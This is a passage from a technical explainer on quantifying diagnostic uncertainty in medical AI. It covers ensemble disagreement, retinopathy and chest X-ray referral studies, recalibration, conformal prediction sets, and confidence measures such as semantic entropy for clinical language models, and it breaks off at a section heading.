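The average entropy of the members' predictions is used to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), which credits this approach to Depeweg and colleagues, explains that fixing one set of weights essentially removes uncertainty about the weights, so any uncertainty left in the prediction should come from the case. The disagreement term, which statisticians call mutual information, is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. It measures how much we would expect to learn about the diagnosis by learning the right weights.

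Now take two patients and an ensemble of ten networks.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Members' probabilities of disease | All ten give 0.50 | Five give 0.05 and five give 0.95 |
| Average prediction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total uncertainty | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of the members | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Disagreement | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |

For Patient A, every network estimates that about half the patients with images like this one are ill. As with the heart tracing from a disconnected lead, the clinician should repeat the scan or order a different test. For Patient B, each network gives a probability close to 0 or 1, and half of them must be wrong. The image may well contain enough information for a diagnosis, so a specialist should read it before anyone orders another. The clinician should also check whether the patient's age, the camera or the suspected disease is unusual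 for the networks' training data.

The split is more useful for deciding what to do with a referred case than for choosing which cases to refer. Either kind of uncertainty can lead to a wrong diagnosis, so Band and colleagues rank patients by the total. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the total depends only on the average predicted probability, so this ranking is the same as ranking by how close the average is to 50%. Any improvement over an ordinary network must therefore come from a better average. Leibig and colleagues use the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the predictions, so it can order patients differently.

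### The retinopathy referral studies

The first large test of these methods for referral was on diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Leibig and colleagues trained dropout networks on 35,126 photographs and tested them on 53,576 more. When they set aside the 20% of cases with the largest standard deviation, accuracy on the rest at detecting any retinopathy was at least 90%, compared with about 87% when they set aside a random 20%. Errors fell from roughly 13 per 100 patients to 8, so the referred fifth contained about 38% of the errors.

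For sight-threatening disease, the AUROC rose from 0.927 with no referrals to 0.956 with 30% referred. On 1,200 photographs from a different collection, it rose from 0.955 to 0.978. The ordinary network output did not give consistent improvements in the same test. The study was retrospective and no clinician read the referred photographs, so it measured accuracy only on the cases that remained.

*A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019) turned the referral task into a public benchmark. Band and colleagues extended it with a larger network, more methods and harder tests. They trained models on American photographs and tested them on 42,670 more from the same source and 2,929 from India, where clinics used different cameras. Each arrow in the table shows the change from no referrals to the stated share of referrals, and every figure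 covers only the patients the model did not refer.

| Method | US accuracy, half referred | India accuracy, half referred | India AUROC for disease, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.6% → 95.9% | 86.2% → 87.6% | 0.92 → 0.55 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% → 97.4% | 86.8% → 88.1% | 0.94 → 0.65 |
| Deep ensemble of three | 90.3% → 97.2% | 87.5% → 92.4% | 0.94 → 0.67 |
| Variational, one normal distribution per weight | 85.7% → 94.5% | 84.1% → 92.1% | 0.91 → 0.93 |

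On the American photographs, referring uncertain cases raised accuracy with every method in the table. Dropout and the ensemble remained more accurate than the ordinary network, but the ordinary network improved by just as much, so most of the benefit came from referral itself, not from the choice of method. This is less favourable to Bayesian methods than Leibig and colleagues' result, although the two studies used different networks.

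The Indian results are more worrying. Before any referrals, the AUROC for disease was higher than on the American photographs, so a hospital that checked only this figure would have thought the software worked well. Yet referring half of the patients to a doctor raised the dropout network's accuracy on the rest by only 1.3 points. With 70% referred, the AUROC on the remaining patients was close to chance for the ordinary network and not far above chance for the dropout network. The most certain predictions must have included serious errors, since a sick patient given a disease probability near zero ranks below almost every healthy one.

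The deep ensemble did better than dropout on accuracy, but its AUROC fell by a similar amount. The simple variational method held up best, even though it was the weakest of the four before referral. Choosing it on that basis would be risky, because it did badly in another test, in which Band and colleagues trained networks on nothing worse than moderate disease and tested them on severe cases. The dropout network made no errors on the remaining patients once it had referred about half, while the ordinary network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more to do the same. The variational method was among those that often gave low uncertainty to the severe cases they missed, so no doctor would have reviewed those patients.

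The best method for flagging errors therefore depends on how the new patients differ from the old ones, which a hospital seldom knows in advance. The hospital can compare the methods by running the referral test on its own past cases, as with the check on deferral rules described earlier.

### Recent work on chest X-rays

If disagreement between sets of weights measures a lack of knowledge, it should shrink as the training data grow. Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, tested this at University Hospital Aachen. They trained ten copies of a chest X-ray classifier on between 0.1% and 100% of 137,593 images and ran each validation image 30 times with dropout on. The standard deviation of the predictions fell with more training data, at every stage of training and for all eight findings, such as fluid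 around the lungs. It rose when a network trained for too long and began to fit accidental details of its training images, even though the network's predictions still looked confident.

The benefit for flagging was smaller. Ranking predictions by their distance from 50% gave an AUROC for errors of 0.74, and adding the standard deviation raised it to 0.77, a statistically clear gain (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.033). All the images came from one institution, and Hauke and colleagues did not compare dropout with an ensemble. A later section covers their experiment in passing the uncertainty signal to a language-model agent.

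Developers also have to decide which weights to treat as uncertain, since sampling all of them may be unnecessary. In *Uncertainty-Aware Classification*, Kampen, Reimann and colleagues (2026) study how this choice affects decisions that combine the model with a human expert in two medical classification tasks. The quality of those combined decisions is closer to what a hospital needs to know than the accuracy of the model alone.

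### MedBayes-Lite and language models

MedBayes-Lite, which appeared in November 2025, applies Monte Carlo dropout to language models that answer medical questions. It runs each question 15 times with dropout on, averages the probabilities of the possible answers, rescales them to improve calibration and refers the case if the resulting confidence is below a threshold. It needs no retraining, but it does require access to the model's internals, so a hospital that rents a language model over the internet generally can't use it. Its main tests used small models that chose from a fixed list of answers without writing a reasoning chain.

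Its developers first claimed that flagging could prevent up to 41% of diagnostic errors, but the abstract of the revised paper no longer includes the claim. The figure came from a simulation, so it doesn't show that clinicians would correct the errors they received. It also means little without the number of referrals, because a hospital could prevent 41% of errors by referring a random 41% of its cases, if the reviewers were always right. The dropout network in Leibig and colleagues' study caught a similar share of errors by referring only 20% of cases.

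The revised results on medical exam questions show why the referral rate matters. With one of the models, MedBayes-Lite cut the expected calibration error from 0.255 to 0.023 and raised selective accuracy from 57% to 82% at the same threshold, but coverage, the share of questions answered, fell from 54% to 10%. The withheld answers included about 97% of the errors, whereas withholding the same number at random would have caught 90%. The unmodified model's confidence ranks the questions about as well, and its risk-coverage curve is slightly better. A hospital with a fixed number of reviewers would therefore catch no more errors with MedBayes-Lite than without it, as its developers acknowledge. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the rescaling, which takes much less computation than running the model 15 times.

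When the developers moved the models to a different exam, the method reduced the rate of confident errors on high-severity questions from about 21% to nearly zero. But at a threshold of 0.7 it also withheld almost every answer, and one model answered only about 2 of the 973 questions. Withholding answers is safe on an unfamiliar exam, but it leaves nearly all the work to clinicians. The confidence scores also hardly changed when the developers corrupted numbers and vital signs in the questions, so the method would probably miss an implausible blood pressure or drug dose.

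In another of the developers' tests, deep ensembles ranked errors best. A five-member ensemble needed 2.85 GB of memory, compared with 0.43 GB for dropout. The difference matters little for models of this size but would matter much more for the largest language models.

### Where the estimates can mislead

Dropout probably does not sample anything close to the true posterior. A true posterior generally narrows as data accumulate, but a 20% dropout rate switches off the same share of units whether the network was trained on a hundred scans or a hundred thousand. The developer also chooses the rate, which affects the size of the spread. In tests of MedBayes-Lite at rates from 10% to 50%, higher rates improved calibration but reduced coverage and worsened the ranking of errors. Dropout also varies only one trained network, so it can't reach a very different set of weights that fits the data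 equally well, as separate training runs sometimes do.

The Aachen results are evidence against part of this objection, since the spread shrank with more data even though the dropout rate stayed the same. This is presumably because the networks learned to give similar answers whichever units were off. A hospital can also use a poor approximation of the posterior if wrong diagnoses tend to get higher uncertainty than correct ones, which it can measure using past cases with known diagnoses. But it shouldn't read the standard deviation as a literal margin of error.

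The entropy split has problems even with perfect samples. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, find several inconsistencies in the two measures and question whether total uncertainty is simply the sum of two parts. Suppose, for example, that an ensemble has learned nothing about a kind of patient, and its members' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Nearly all of the uncertainty should be epistemic, yet the formula gives 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty, measured as disagreement between members, and 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty.

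One alternative is to replace entropy with another measure. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) uses a family of measures that includes the Brier score. With the Brier score, the disagreement term becomes the variance of the members' predictions, but in the example above that variance is still only a third of the total.

A similar problem affects Patient A. Ten networks that were never trained on a certain kind of image may all give 50%, and the formula would class all the uncertainty as aleatoric for a case that a specialist finds easy. Low disagreement is therefore only weak evidence that the networks have the relevant knowledge, although high disagreement is good evidence that they lack it. If a repeated scan doesn't help Patient A, the clinician should still consult a specialist.

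The most dangerous errors are those on which all the networks agree. Members of an ensemble usually share training data, labels and design, so they can make the same mistakes. If all ten give the newborn a 99% chance of a disease that the child doesn't have, the disagreement is zero and the total uncertainty is only 0.08 bits. Any threshold low enough to flag this case would leave the system too few cases to be useful. The Indian photographs show that confident errors like this occur with real patients. Leibig and colleagues found that their networks' sensitivity to unfamiliar images depended on the task. Language models have the same weakness. According to WashU Engineering's *Clinical AI that is more honest about what it doesn’t know*, many clinical language models had almost no measured uncertainty before researchers at Washington University in St. Louis adjusted them. The adjusted models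 gave higher uncertainty to difficult high-risk cases.

Training ensemble members on different hospitals' data should make them less likely to all fail on the same kinds of patients, but adding more members with the same training data won't. Conformal prediction, which the next section explains, doesn't solve this problem either, because its usual guarantee assumes that new patients resemble the ones used to set it up. When a hospital can name how some patients differ from those in the training data, a simple rule is more reliable than any of these estimates. For example, a program that checks the patient's age before running the model would send a newborn's electrocardiogram straight to a pediatric cardiologist.

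## Recalibration and conformal prediction

A hospital can improve a diagnostic model's uncertainty estimates without retraining the model if it has past cases with known diagnoses that the developer did not use in training. Recalibration uses these cases to adjust the model's probabilities until they match how often the model is right. Conformal prediction uses them to replace a single diagnosis with a set of possible diagnoses, designed to include the correct one in a chosen percentage of cases on average. Both methods take far less computation than an ensemble, but neither gives the model new medical knowledge.

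### Recalibration

Neural networks are often overconfident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) suggest in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this happens because, once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, further training can still reduce the loss by pushing its probabilities closer to 0 and 1. They compared several corrections, most of which adjust the log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)). The log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50% and about 4.6 at 99%. The function σ converts log-odds back into a probability.

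| Method | New probability | What it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(z/T) | One number, T. If T is above 1, every probability moves towards 50% |
| Platt scaling | σ(az + b) | Two numbers. a stretches or compresses the log-odds and b shifts them all up or down |
| Isotonic regression | A staircase that never goes down as p rises | The position and height of each step |

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling use the parameter values that make the known outcomes most probable. Isotonic regression minimises the squared difference between its output and the outcomes, coded as 1 or 0.

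The model in the first section gave 99% confidence to half its cases and got 90% of them right. It gave 95% confidence to the other half and got 50% right. Fitting a temperature to these cases gives T ≈ 3.7, which lowers the confidence to 78% and 69% and reduces the ECE from 0.27 to 0.16. Temperature scaling can't lower the weaker half to 50%, because dividing log-odds by a positive number keeps any probability above 50% above 50%. Platt scaling, with a ≈ 1.33 and b ≈ −3.9, and isotonic regression both return exactly 90% and 50%.

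None of these functions reverses the order of two cases, although isotonic regression can create ties. The AUROC for errors therefore stays at 0.74, and a hospital that reviews the least confident half will review the same patients as before. But the hospital can now choose a review threshold by weighing the harm of errors against the burden of reviews.

This holds when the method rescales the confidence score itself. If Platt scaling instead rescales the probability of disease, patients keep their order from least to most likely to be ill, but the shift b changes which of them are closest to 50%. With three or more diagnoses, even temperature scaling can change the order of patients by confidence. For example, if one patient's probabilities are 55%, 22.5% and 22.5%, and another's are 50%, 49% and 1%, setting T = 2 lowers the leading probabilities to 44% and 47%, so the first patient's diagnosis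 becomes the less certain one.

Guo and colleagues tested recalibration methods on a network that sorted photographs into 100 categories. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%. A more flexible method, which fitted thousands of parameters to the same held-out images, increased the ECE to 25%. Simple methods are therefore usually a better choice for a hospital with few labelled cases.

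Recalibration also works on language models, but it can make a nearly useless confidence score look good. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two small open models on multiple-choice medical exam questions. Scaling with a single temperature removed 82% to 93% of the ECE. For the Jais model on Arabic questions, the ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.04, but the AUROC for errors was only 0.58. The model was right on 31% of questions, and after scaling its confidence was close to 31% on nearly all of them. The Qwen model's confidence on English questions was more useful, with an AUROC of 0.73. Answering only the fifth of questions on which it was most confident cut its error rate from 44% to 10%.

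### Building a conformal set

The usual version, split conformal prediction, has three steps:

1. Score each calibration case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. If a patient had pneumonia and the model gave pneumonia 70%, the score is 0.30.
2. Sort the scores and take a cutoff. With n cases and a target error rate α, the cutoff is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 cases and a 10% target, this is 100 × 0.9, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score.
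3. For a new patient, score every possible diagnosis in the same way and keep those at or below the cutoff.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.80, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. The set's size can serve as a flag.

| Model's probabilities | Conformal set | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia 85%, heart failure 10%, lung clot 5% | Pneumonia | Accept |
| Pneumonia 50%, heart failure 35%, lung clot 15% | Pneumonia, heart failure | Escalate |
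| Seven diagnoses, none above 18% | Empty | Escalate |

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 calibration patients, the score of that patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any position among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. With only eight calibration patients, the threshold would be the ninth smallest calibration score, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every diagnosis.

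This argument holds even for a poor model, though a poor model gets larger sets. In Mariya's tests, set coverage, the share of sets that contained the right answer, was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings. But to reach a 90% target, sets of randomly chosen options would need to contain 90% of the answer options on average, and the models' sets contained 63% for Qwen in English and 89% for Jais in Arabic.

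For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the method amounts to setting two thresholds on the probability of disease and escalating cases that fall between them. This resembles the band in the section on costs, but these thresholds come from a target error rate and don't reflect how much worse a missed disease is than a false alarm.

### An early test on prostate biopsies

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, tested this kind of flag on biopsies from a Swedish screening trial. They trained an ensemble of networks on 6,951 biopsies and used 837 others to set separate cutoffs for benign and cancerous tissue. On 794 new biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners, the networks alone made 14 errors. With a target error rate of 0.1%, conformal prediction flagged 175 biopsies, or 22%, and made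 one error, a missed cancer, on the other 619.

The study was retrospective, and the count leaves out any errors that pathologists would make on the flagged biopsies. The measured error rate of about 0.1% is not guaranteed. By the formula above, guaranteeing that rate for each class would require at least 999 calibration cases per class, but the study had 471 benign and 366 cancerous ones. One error in 794 is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.7%.

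Olsson and colleagues also tested 179 biopsies of unusual tissue, including benign growths that resemble cancer. The networks alone got 44 wrong. With conformal prediction, the system flagged 143 and made three errors, which they report as 2% of all 179. But all three errors were among the 36 answers the system accepted, so 8% of the accepted answers were wrong. Flagging most of the unfamiliar tissue was useful, but the accepted answers were much less reliable than those for ordinary biopsies.

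The sets were less specific for grading cancers. At an 80% target, 37% of cancers received a single correct grade and 43% several grades. The multiple grades partly reflect disagreement among experts. On 87 other biopsies that 23 specialists had graded independently, the sets contained 83% of the specialists' individual grades. When experts disagree about a biopsy, two possible grades may describe it better than one.

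### What the guarantee covers

The formal guarantee is

P(true diagnosis is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

Conformal prediction requires the calibration cases and the new patient to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of what we observe. The probability that the prediction set includes the correct diagnosis is an average over patients and over the calibration cases the hospital happened to collect.

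Prediction sets can meet a coverage target on average and still fail badly for some groups of patients. Suppose a hospital with a 90% target sees 900 patients with common diseases and 100 with rare ones. If the sets contain the true diagnosis for 95% of the common cases and 45% of the rare ones, they contain it for 855 + 45 = 900 of the 1,000 patients. This meets the target, but the sets omit the true diagnosis for 55 of the 100 patients with rare diseases.

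Something similar happened in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026), which predicted deaths rather than diagnoses from intensive-care records at 82 American hospitals. For one model, overall set coverage was 89.5%, but the sets included death for only 16.1% of the patients who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so nearly all the permitted errors could occur among them. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) reported a milder version of the problem in skin photographs, where set coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for melanoma, the more dangerous condition.

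Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over calibration sets, but a hospital normally calibrates once and then uses the same cutoff for many patients. With ten calibration cases and a 10% target error rate, the cutoff is the largest of the ten scores. If all ten cases come from the easiest 85% of patients, the prediction sets' coverage will be below 85%. The chance of this is 0.85^10, or about 20%. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, measured a rate of 19% on images of colon tissue. With 200 calibration cases, the problem disappeared.

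The most important limit for flagging is that the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to the accepted answers, which are the cases where the test returns a single answer. Mehrtens and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no test with 90% set coverage. It might return the right single answer for 80% of patients, the wrong one for 10% and both answers for the other 10%, so about 89% of the accepted answers would be right. But it could also reach 90% coverage by returning both answers for 90% of patients and a wrong single answer for the rest, in which case every accepted answer would be wrong.

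In practice, single-diagnosis sets tend to be more accurate than other sets, but Mehrtens and colleagues attribute this to the network's own confidence. They recommend choosing a confidence threshold directly, using a statistical method that bounds the error rate among accepted answers. This method is better when a hospital wants to control the errors that no clinician will see. It needs enough labelled cases above the threshold to estimate the network's accuracy on them.

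### Separate cutoffs and their cost

Class-conditional prediction calculates a separate cutoff for each diagnosis, using only calibration patients who had that disease, so the guarantee holds for each disease separately. In the example with rare diseases, the cutoffs for those diseases would have to be much more lenient, so the sets of many patients with common illnesses would also include a rare disease. More of these patients would then go to a clinician.

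You et al. calibrated separately by outcome and by predicted risk. Among patients who died, the share whose prediction sets included death rose from 16.1% to 90.8%. But 63.7% of all patients received both answers and would need review if the hospital escalated every such case. The model predicted death too inaccurately for its sets to include most deaths while still giving most patients a single answer.

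Group-conditional prediction sets a separate cutoff for each group of patients, such as an age band. You et al. grouped patients by whether their records included a particular measurement. Across six combinations of data and model, the worse-off group's distance from the target fell by a median of 1.9 percentage points. Most of the gain disappeared when they examined hospitals one at a time, because a shortfall at one hospital can cancel an excess at another in the pooled figures. A hospital should therefore ask for results from individual sites as well as the average.

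Each extra cutoff also needs its own calibration cases. For a 10% target, each disease or group needs at least nine cases, but Kladny and colleagues' results suggest that a dependable cutoff needs closer to 200. Few hospitals have that many labelled cases of a rare disease.

### Conformal sets for clinical language models

Because language models don't output a probability for each disease, most clinical studies of conformal sets use multiple-choice questions. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), a typical example, uses the model's scores for the answer letters, sets aside 30% of the questions for calibration and has a 90% target.

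The guarantee doesn't extend to each kind of question. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that, on diagnosis questions, the sets contained the right answer 85.2% of the time for Llama 3.1 70B and 95.3% for DeepSeek-R1 70B, against a target of 90%. The sets averaged only 1.09 and 1.19 options respectively, so few questions would have gone to a clinician. Such small sets are more practical than the large ones in Mariya's tests, but the 15% of Llama's sets without the right answer would mostly have looked like confident diagnoses.

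In *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026) used real clinical notes to ask GPT-4o, 30 times per patient, whether someone in intensive care with acute kidney failure was at high risk of dying in hospital. They combined its answers with the probabilities of the words "yes" and "no". The prediction sets contained the true outcome 90.4% of the time, but the model's answers were right only 53% of the time, so at least about 37% of the sets must have contained both outcomes.

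Many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities of their words, but this may not matter much for conformal prediction. In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Ashby, Nguyen and Luo reviewed 106 studies of conformal methods for language models. They expected methods without access to those probabilities to do worse, but on average those methods came closer to the target coverage and produced smaller prediction sets. One possible reason is that comparing the meaning of repeated answers is less sensitive to phrasing than using word probabilities. The review isn't specific to medicine, so a hospital would still need to check this finding on its own cases.

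### Moving to another hospital

New scanners, laboratories and patients can break exchangeability. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes an extreme case with models for chronic kidney disease. Coverage of the prediction sets fell from 97% on the original data to 22% on another hospital's, against a target of 90%. Two of the models returned a single answer for at least 99% of the new patients, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong. A flag based on set size would have flagged almost none of these patients.

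Recalculating the cutoff from local cases usually restores set coverage. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour classifier on tissue images from three clinics, and its sets fell short of the coverage target at two others. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics fixed this. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) reports similar results for models that predict deaths from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Coverage for some models fell well short on patients from new cohorts, and calibrating on those patients' outcomes brought it close to 90%. A new cutoff doesn't make the model more accurate, though, so the repaired sets may be too large to be useful.

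A small local sample may be enough to detect a problem. Olsson and colleagues needed 49 biopsies to detect the effect of a new scanner, and 10 or 12 when the laboratory was also different. A hospital can run this check before it relies on the flags. COMPOSER, a sepsis system covered in a later section, instead uses conformal prediction to withhold answers for individual patients who look unfamiliar.

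If the new hospital has few known diagnoses, it can weight the old calibration cases to resemble its own patients. For example, if patients over 70 make up twice as large a share there, each calibration case over 70 counts twice as much as before when the program sets the cutoff. This works only if patients of the same age have the same mix of diseases and scores at both hospitals, so it can't correct for a new scanner that changes every image. Another approach keeps adjusting the cutoff as true outcomes arrive. In tests on business data, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that this restored average set coverage after a severe shift but made the sets much less informative.

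### When the disease becomes rarer or more common

Moving a model to a site with a different prevalence breaks its calibration even if the disease looks exactly the same there. Suppose a model was calibrated at a hospital where 20% of patients had the disease, and is then used at a clinic where 5% have it. At the hospital, of every 100 patients given a probability of 30%, 30 were ill and 70 were healthy. At the clinic, ill patients are a quarter as common (5/20) and healthy ones about 1.19 times as common (95/80). Clinic patients given a probability of 30% would therefore include 7.5 ill patients for every 83 healthy ones, so their true probability of disease is about 8%.

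Bayes' rule gives the correction directly:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

Here the prior odds fall from 1/4 to 1/19, so the clinic should multiply every patient's odds by 4/19, or about 0.21. With the costs and the fallible specialist used earlier, the system should escalate patients whose probability of illness is between 2.5% and 19%. The correction lowers this patient's probability from 30% to about 8%, so the system refers the patient to a clinician instead of calling them ill.

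The correction subtracts 1.56 from every patient's log-odds. This is Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −1.56. Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it has no shift term. The clinic needs only an estimate of its own prevalence, perhaps from recent records. But the formula assumes that ill patients are similar at both places, and that healthy patients are too. If disease at the clinic is also milder, the clinic has to refit the probabilities on local cases.

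Prevalence also affects the coverage of conformal sets. Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues balanced their data so that half the patients had died. Their sets contained the true outcome for 99.7% of patients who died and 81.1% of survivors, an average of 90.4%. In the original group only 19.3% died, so the same sets would cover about 85% of patients (0.193 × 99.7% + 0.807 × 81.1%). Weighting the calibration cases to match the real death rate would correct the average. Class-conditional cutoffs would avoid the problem, because sets that reach 90% coverage for each outcome also reach 90% for any mix of outcomes.

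Correcting the probabilities doesn't remove the need for a separate cutoff for each outcome. You et al. multiplied their model's predicted odds of death by 1/4, close to the factor in the example, and recalculated the cutoffs from all outcomes pooled together. The ranking of patients stayed the same and overall set coverage remained between 89% and 90%, but the sets now included death for only 2.4% of the patients who died. A clinic that lowers its probabilities for a rarer disease should therefore check set coverage among patients who have that disease before it accepts any single-diagnosis set.

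## Measuring a language model's confidence in a diagnosis

Recalibration and conformal prediction both start from a numerical score for each diagnosis. Researchers have to derive a language model's score from its word probabilities or its answers, and the score depends heavily on the method.

### Why a word's probability is not a disease's

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or part of one. In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) describe a model that wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", a kind of drug poisoning. The phrase has five tokens: "Ant", "ich", "olin", "ergic" and "toxicity". The first had a low probability, but little else could follow "Ant", so the later tokens had high probabilities. They raised the average to 0.754, which looks like fair confidence in a diagnosis that was wrong.

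Multiplying the token probabilities avoids this problem. If the first token has a probability of 0.10 and the other four have 0.95 each, the average is 0.78 but the product is 0.08. However, the product shrinks as names get longer, and it covers only one of several names for the same disease. Even adding the products for every synonym would give only the probability that the model writes this diagnosis after this description. That probability depends on how often similar texts mention the disease, and rare diseases appear far more often in case reports than in clinics.

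Gao and colleagues tried three ways to get a usable probability of disease from Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B. Comparing the scores for the letters "A" and "B" gave the chance-level results described in the first section. Asking how likely the patient was to have each disease worked no better. The stated percentages had a mean AUROC for disease of 0.509, and their ECE ranged from 0.25 to 0.77. When the researchers added the patient's sex to the description, Llama3's ECE for heart failure fell from 0.77 to 0.01. Stating about 11% for everyone, the share of patients who had heart failure, would also bring the ECE close to zero, so the fall doesn't show that the model had learned to recognise the disease.

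For the third method, Gao and colleagues trained a classifier on the numbers in the model's last layer after it had processed a patient's data (4,096 numbers for Mistral and 8,192 for Llama3). For sepsis, this classifier performed nearly as well as the ordinary one trained on the raw data. The language model's internal state therefore contained information about the patient that was missing from its letters and percentages. But the method needs labelled patient data, and a hospital that has such data can train the ordinary classifier instead.

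### Four measures of confidence in an answer

Most later studies estimate how likely the model's answer is to be right, which is an easier problem and is enough for flagging. Researchers mainly use four measures.

| Measure | What it is | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The probability the model gave to the answer it wrote | Access to the model's internal probabilities |
| Verbalised confidence | The figure the model states when asked how sure it is | At most one extra question |
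| Sample consistency | The share of repeated runs that give the most common answer | Usually 10 to 20 runs |
| Semantic entropy | How widely repeated answers spread over different meanings | The same runs and a way to group synonyms |

Token probability works best on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that GPT-4o's token probabilities predicted errors on American medical licensing questions with an AUROC of 0.87. For Llama 3.1 70B, the AUROC was 0.84 with token probability but 0.77 with perplexity, which averages over the tokens of the answer. Token probabilities are not available for many commercial models.

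Repeated runs differ because the model draws each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible tokens. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. At a temperature of zero, the model nearly always writes the same thing, so consistency across runs doesn't indicate how confident it is in the diagnosis.

Repeated runs can reveal uncertainty that token probabilities miss. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a very small model that answered "D" to a general-knowledge question whose right answer was "B". Its token entropy was 0.000 bits, which implies a probability near 100% for "D", but five further runs gave D, A, B, D and C, an entropy of 1.92 bits. At that probability, the model would almost never have given another answer, so the repeated runs presumably used a different temperature or answer format. Consistency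 scores from different settings are therefore not comparable.

### Semantic entropy on ten diagnoses

Suppose a model diagnoses the same patient with chest pain ten times.

| Answer | Runs | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 3 | Heart attack |
| Myocardial infarction | 2 | Heart attack |
| Acute MI | 1 | Heart attack |
| Pulmonary embolism | 2 | Lung clot |
| Blood clot in the lung | 1 | Lung clot |
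| Aortic dissection | 1 | Torn aorta |

A program that compares only the wording finds six different answers, the commonest of which appears in 30% of runs. Their entropy is 2.45 bits, not far below the maximum of 3.32 for ten runs. Grouping the answers by meaning leaves three diagnoses with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. Semantic entropy is the entropy of these shares:

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 1.30 bits

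Dividing this entropy by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence score, here 1 − 1.30/3.32, or 0.61. Without grouping the answers by meaning, the score would be 0.26, and the system might flag the patient only because the disease has several names. This is why semantic entropy did much better than entropy computed from token sequences when *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* tested both on general question sets.

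Sample consistency would be 60% for this patient, and it would still be 60% if the other four runs had all named a lung clot. Semantic entropy would fall to 0.97 bits in that second case, because the runs would name only two diagnoses.

Two answers usually go in the same group only if each implies the other. In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered each question about an image 15 times, and the same model then judged whether pairs of answers implied each other. Fifteen answers make 105 pairs, so grouping them can add noticeably to the computation. The rule also separates "bacterial pneumonia" from "pneumonia", because the first implies the second but not the reverse. Counting them as different diagnoses raises the entropy, even where a doctor would treat them alike.

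With multiple-choice questions, answers can be grouped by the lettered option the model picks. *Calibrated?* (2026) runs each question ten times and reshuffles the options each time, so a habit of picking the first option shows up as disagreement between runs. The paper cites two earlier studies for the claim that semantic entropy is the most consistently calibrated measure in clinical question answering.

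### The baseline from older models

Researchers first compared these measures on open-ended medical cases with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3. They ran each model 15 times per case, and physicians graded the answers. Sample consistency was generally the best at ranking errors. Its strongest version converted each answer into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. On diagnosis questions, this had an AUROC for errors of 0.68 to 0.79, depending on the model. But almost all the similarity scores fell between 0.8 and 1.0, so a hospital would have to recalibrate them before reading them as probabilities. Having GPT-4 count the matching answers instead gave a slightly lower AUROC (0.66 to 0.74) but better calibration. Verbalised confidence was consistently too high.

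The next generation of models did no better at rating their confidence about images. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* tested three of them on X-rays of children's wrists. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's confidence averaged 79.0 on correct answers and 79.2 on incorrect ones, and GPT-4o's average was higher on incorrect answers. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, the correlation between stated certainty and accuracy never exceeded 0.124.

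### Stated confidence in newer models

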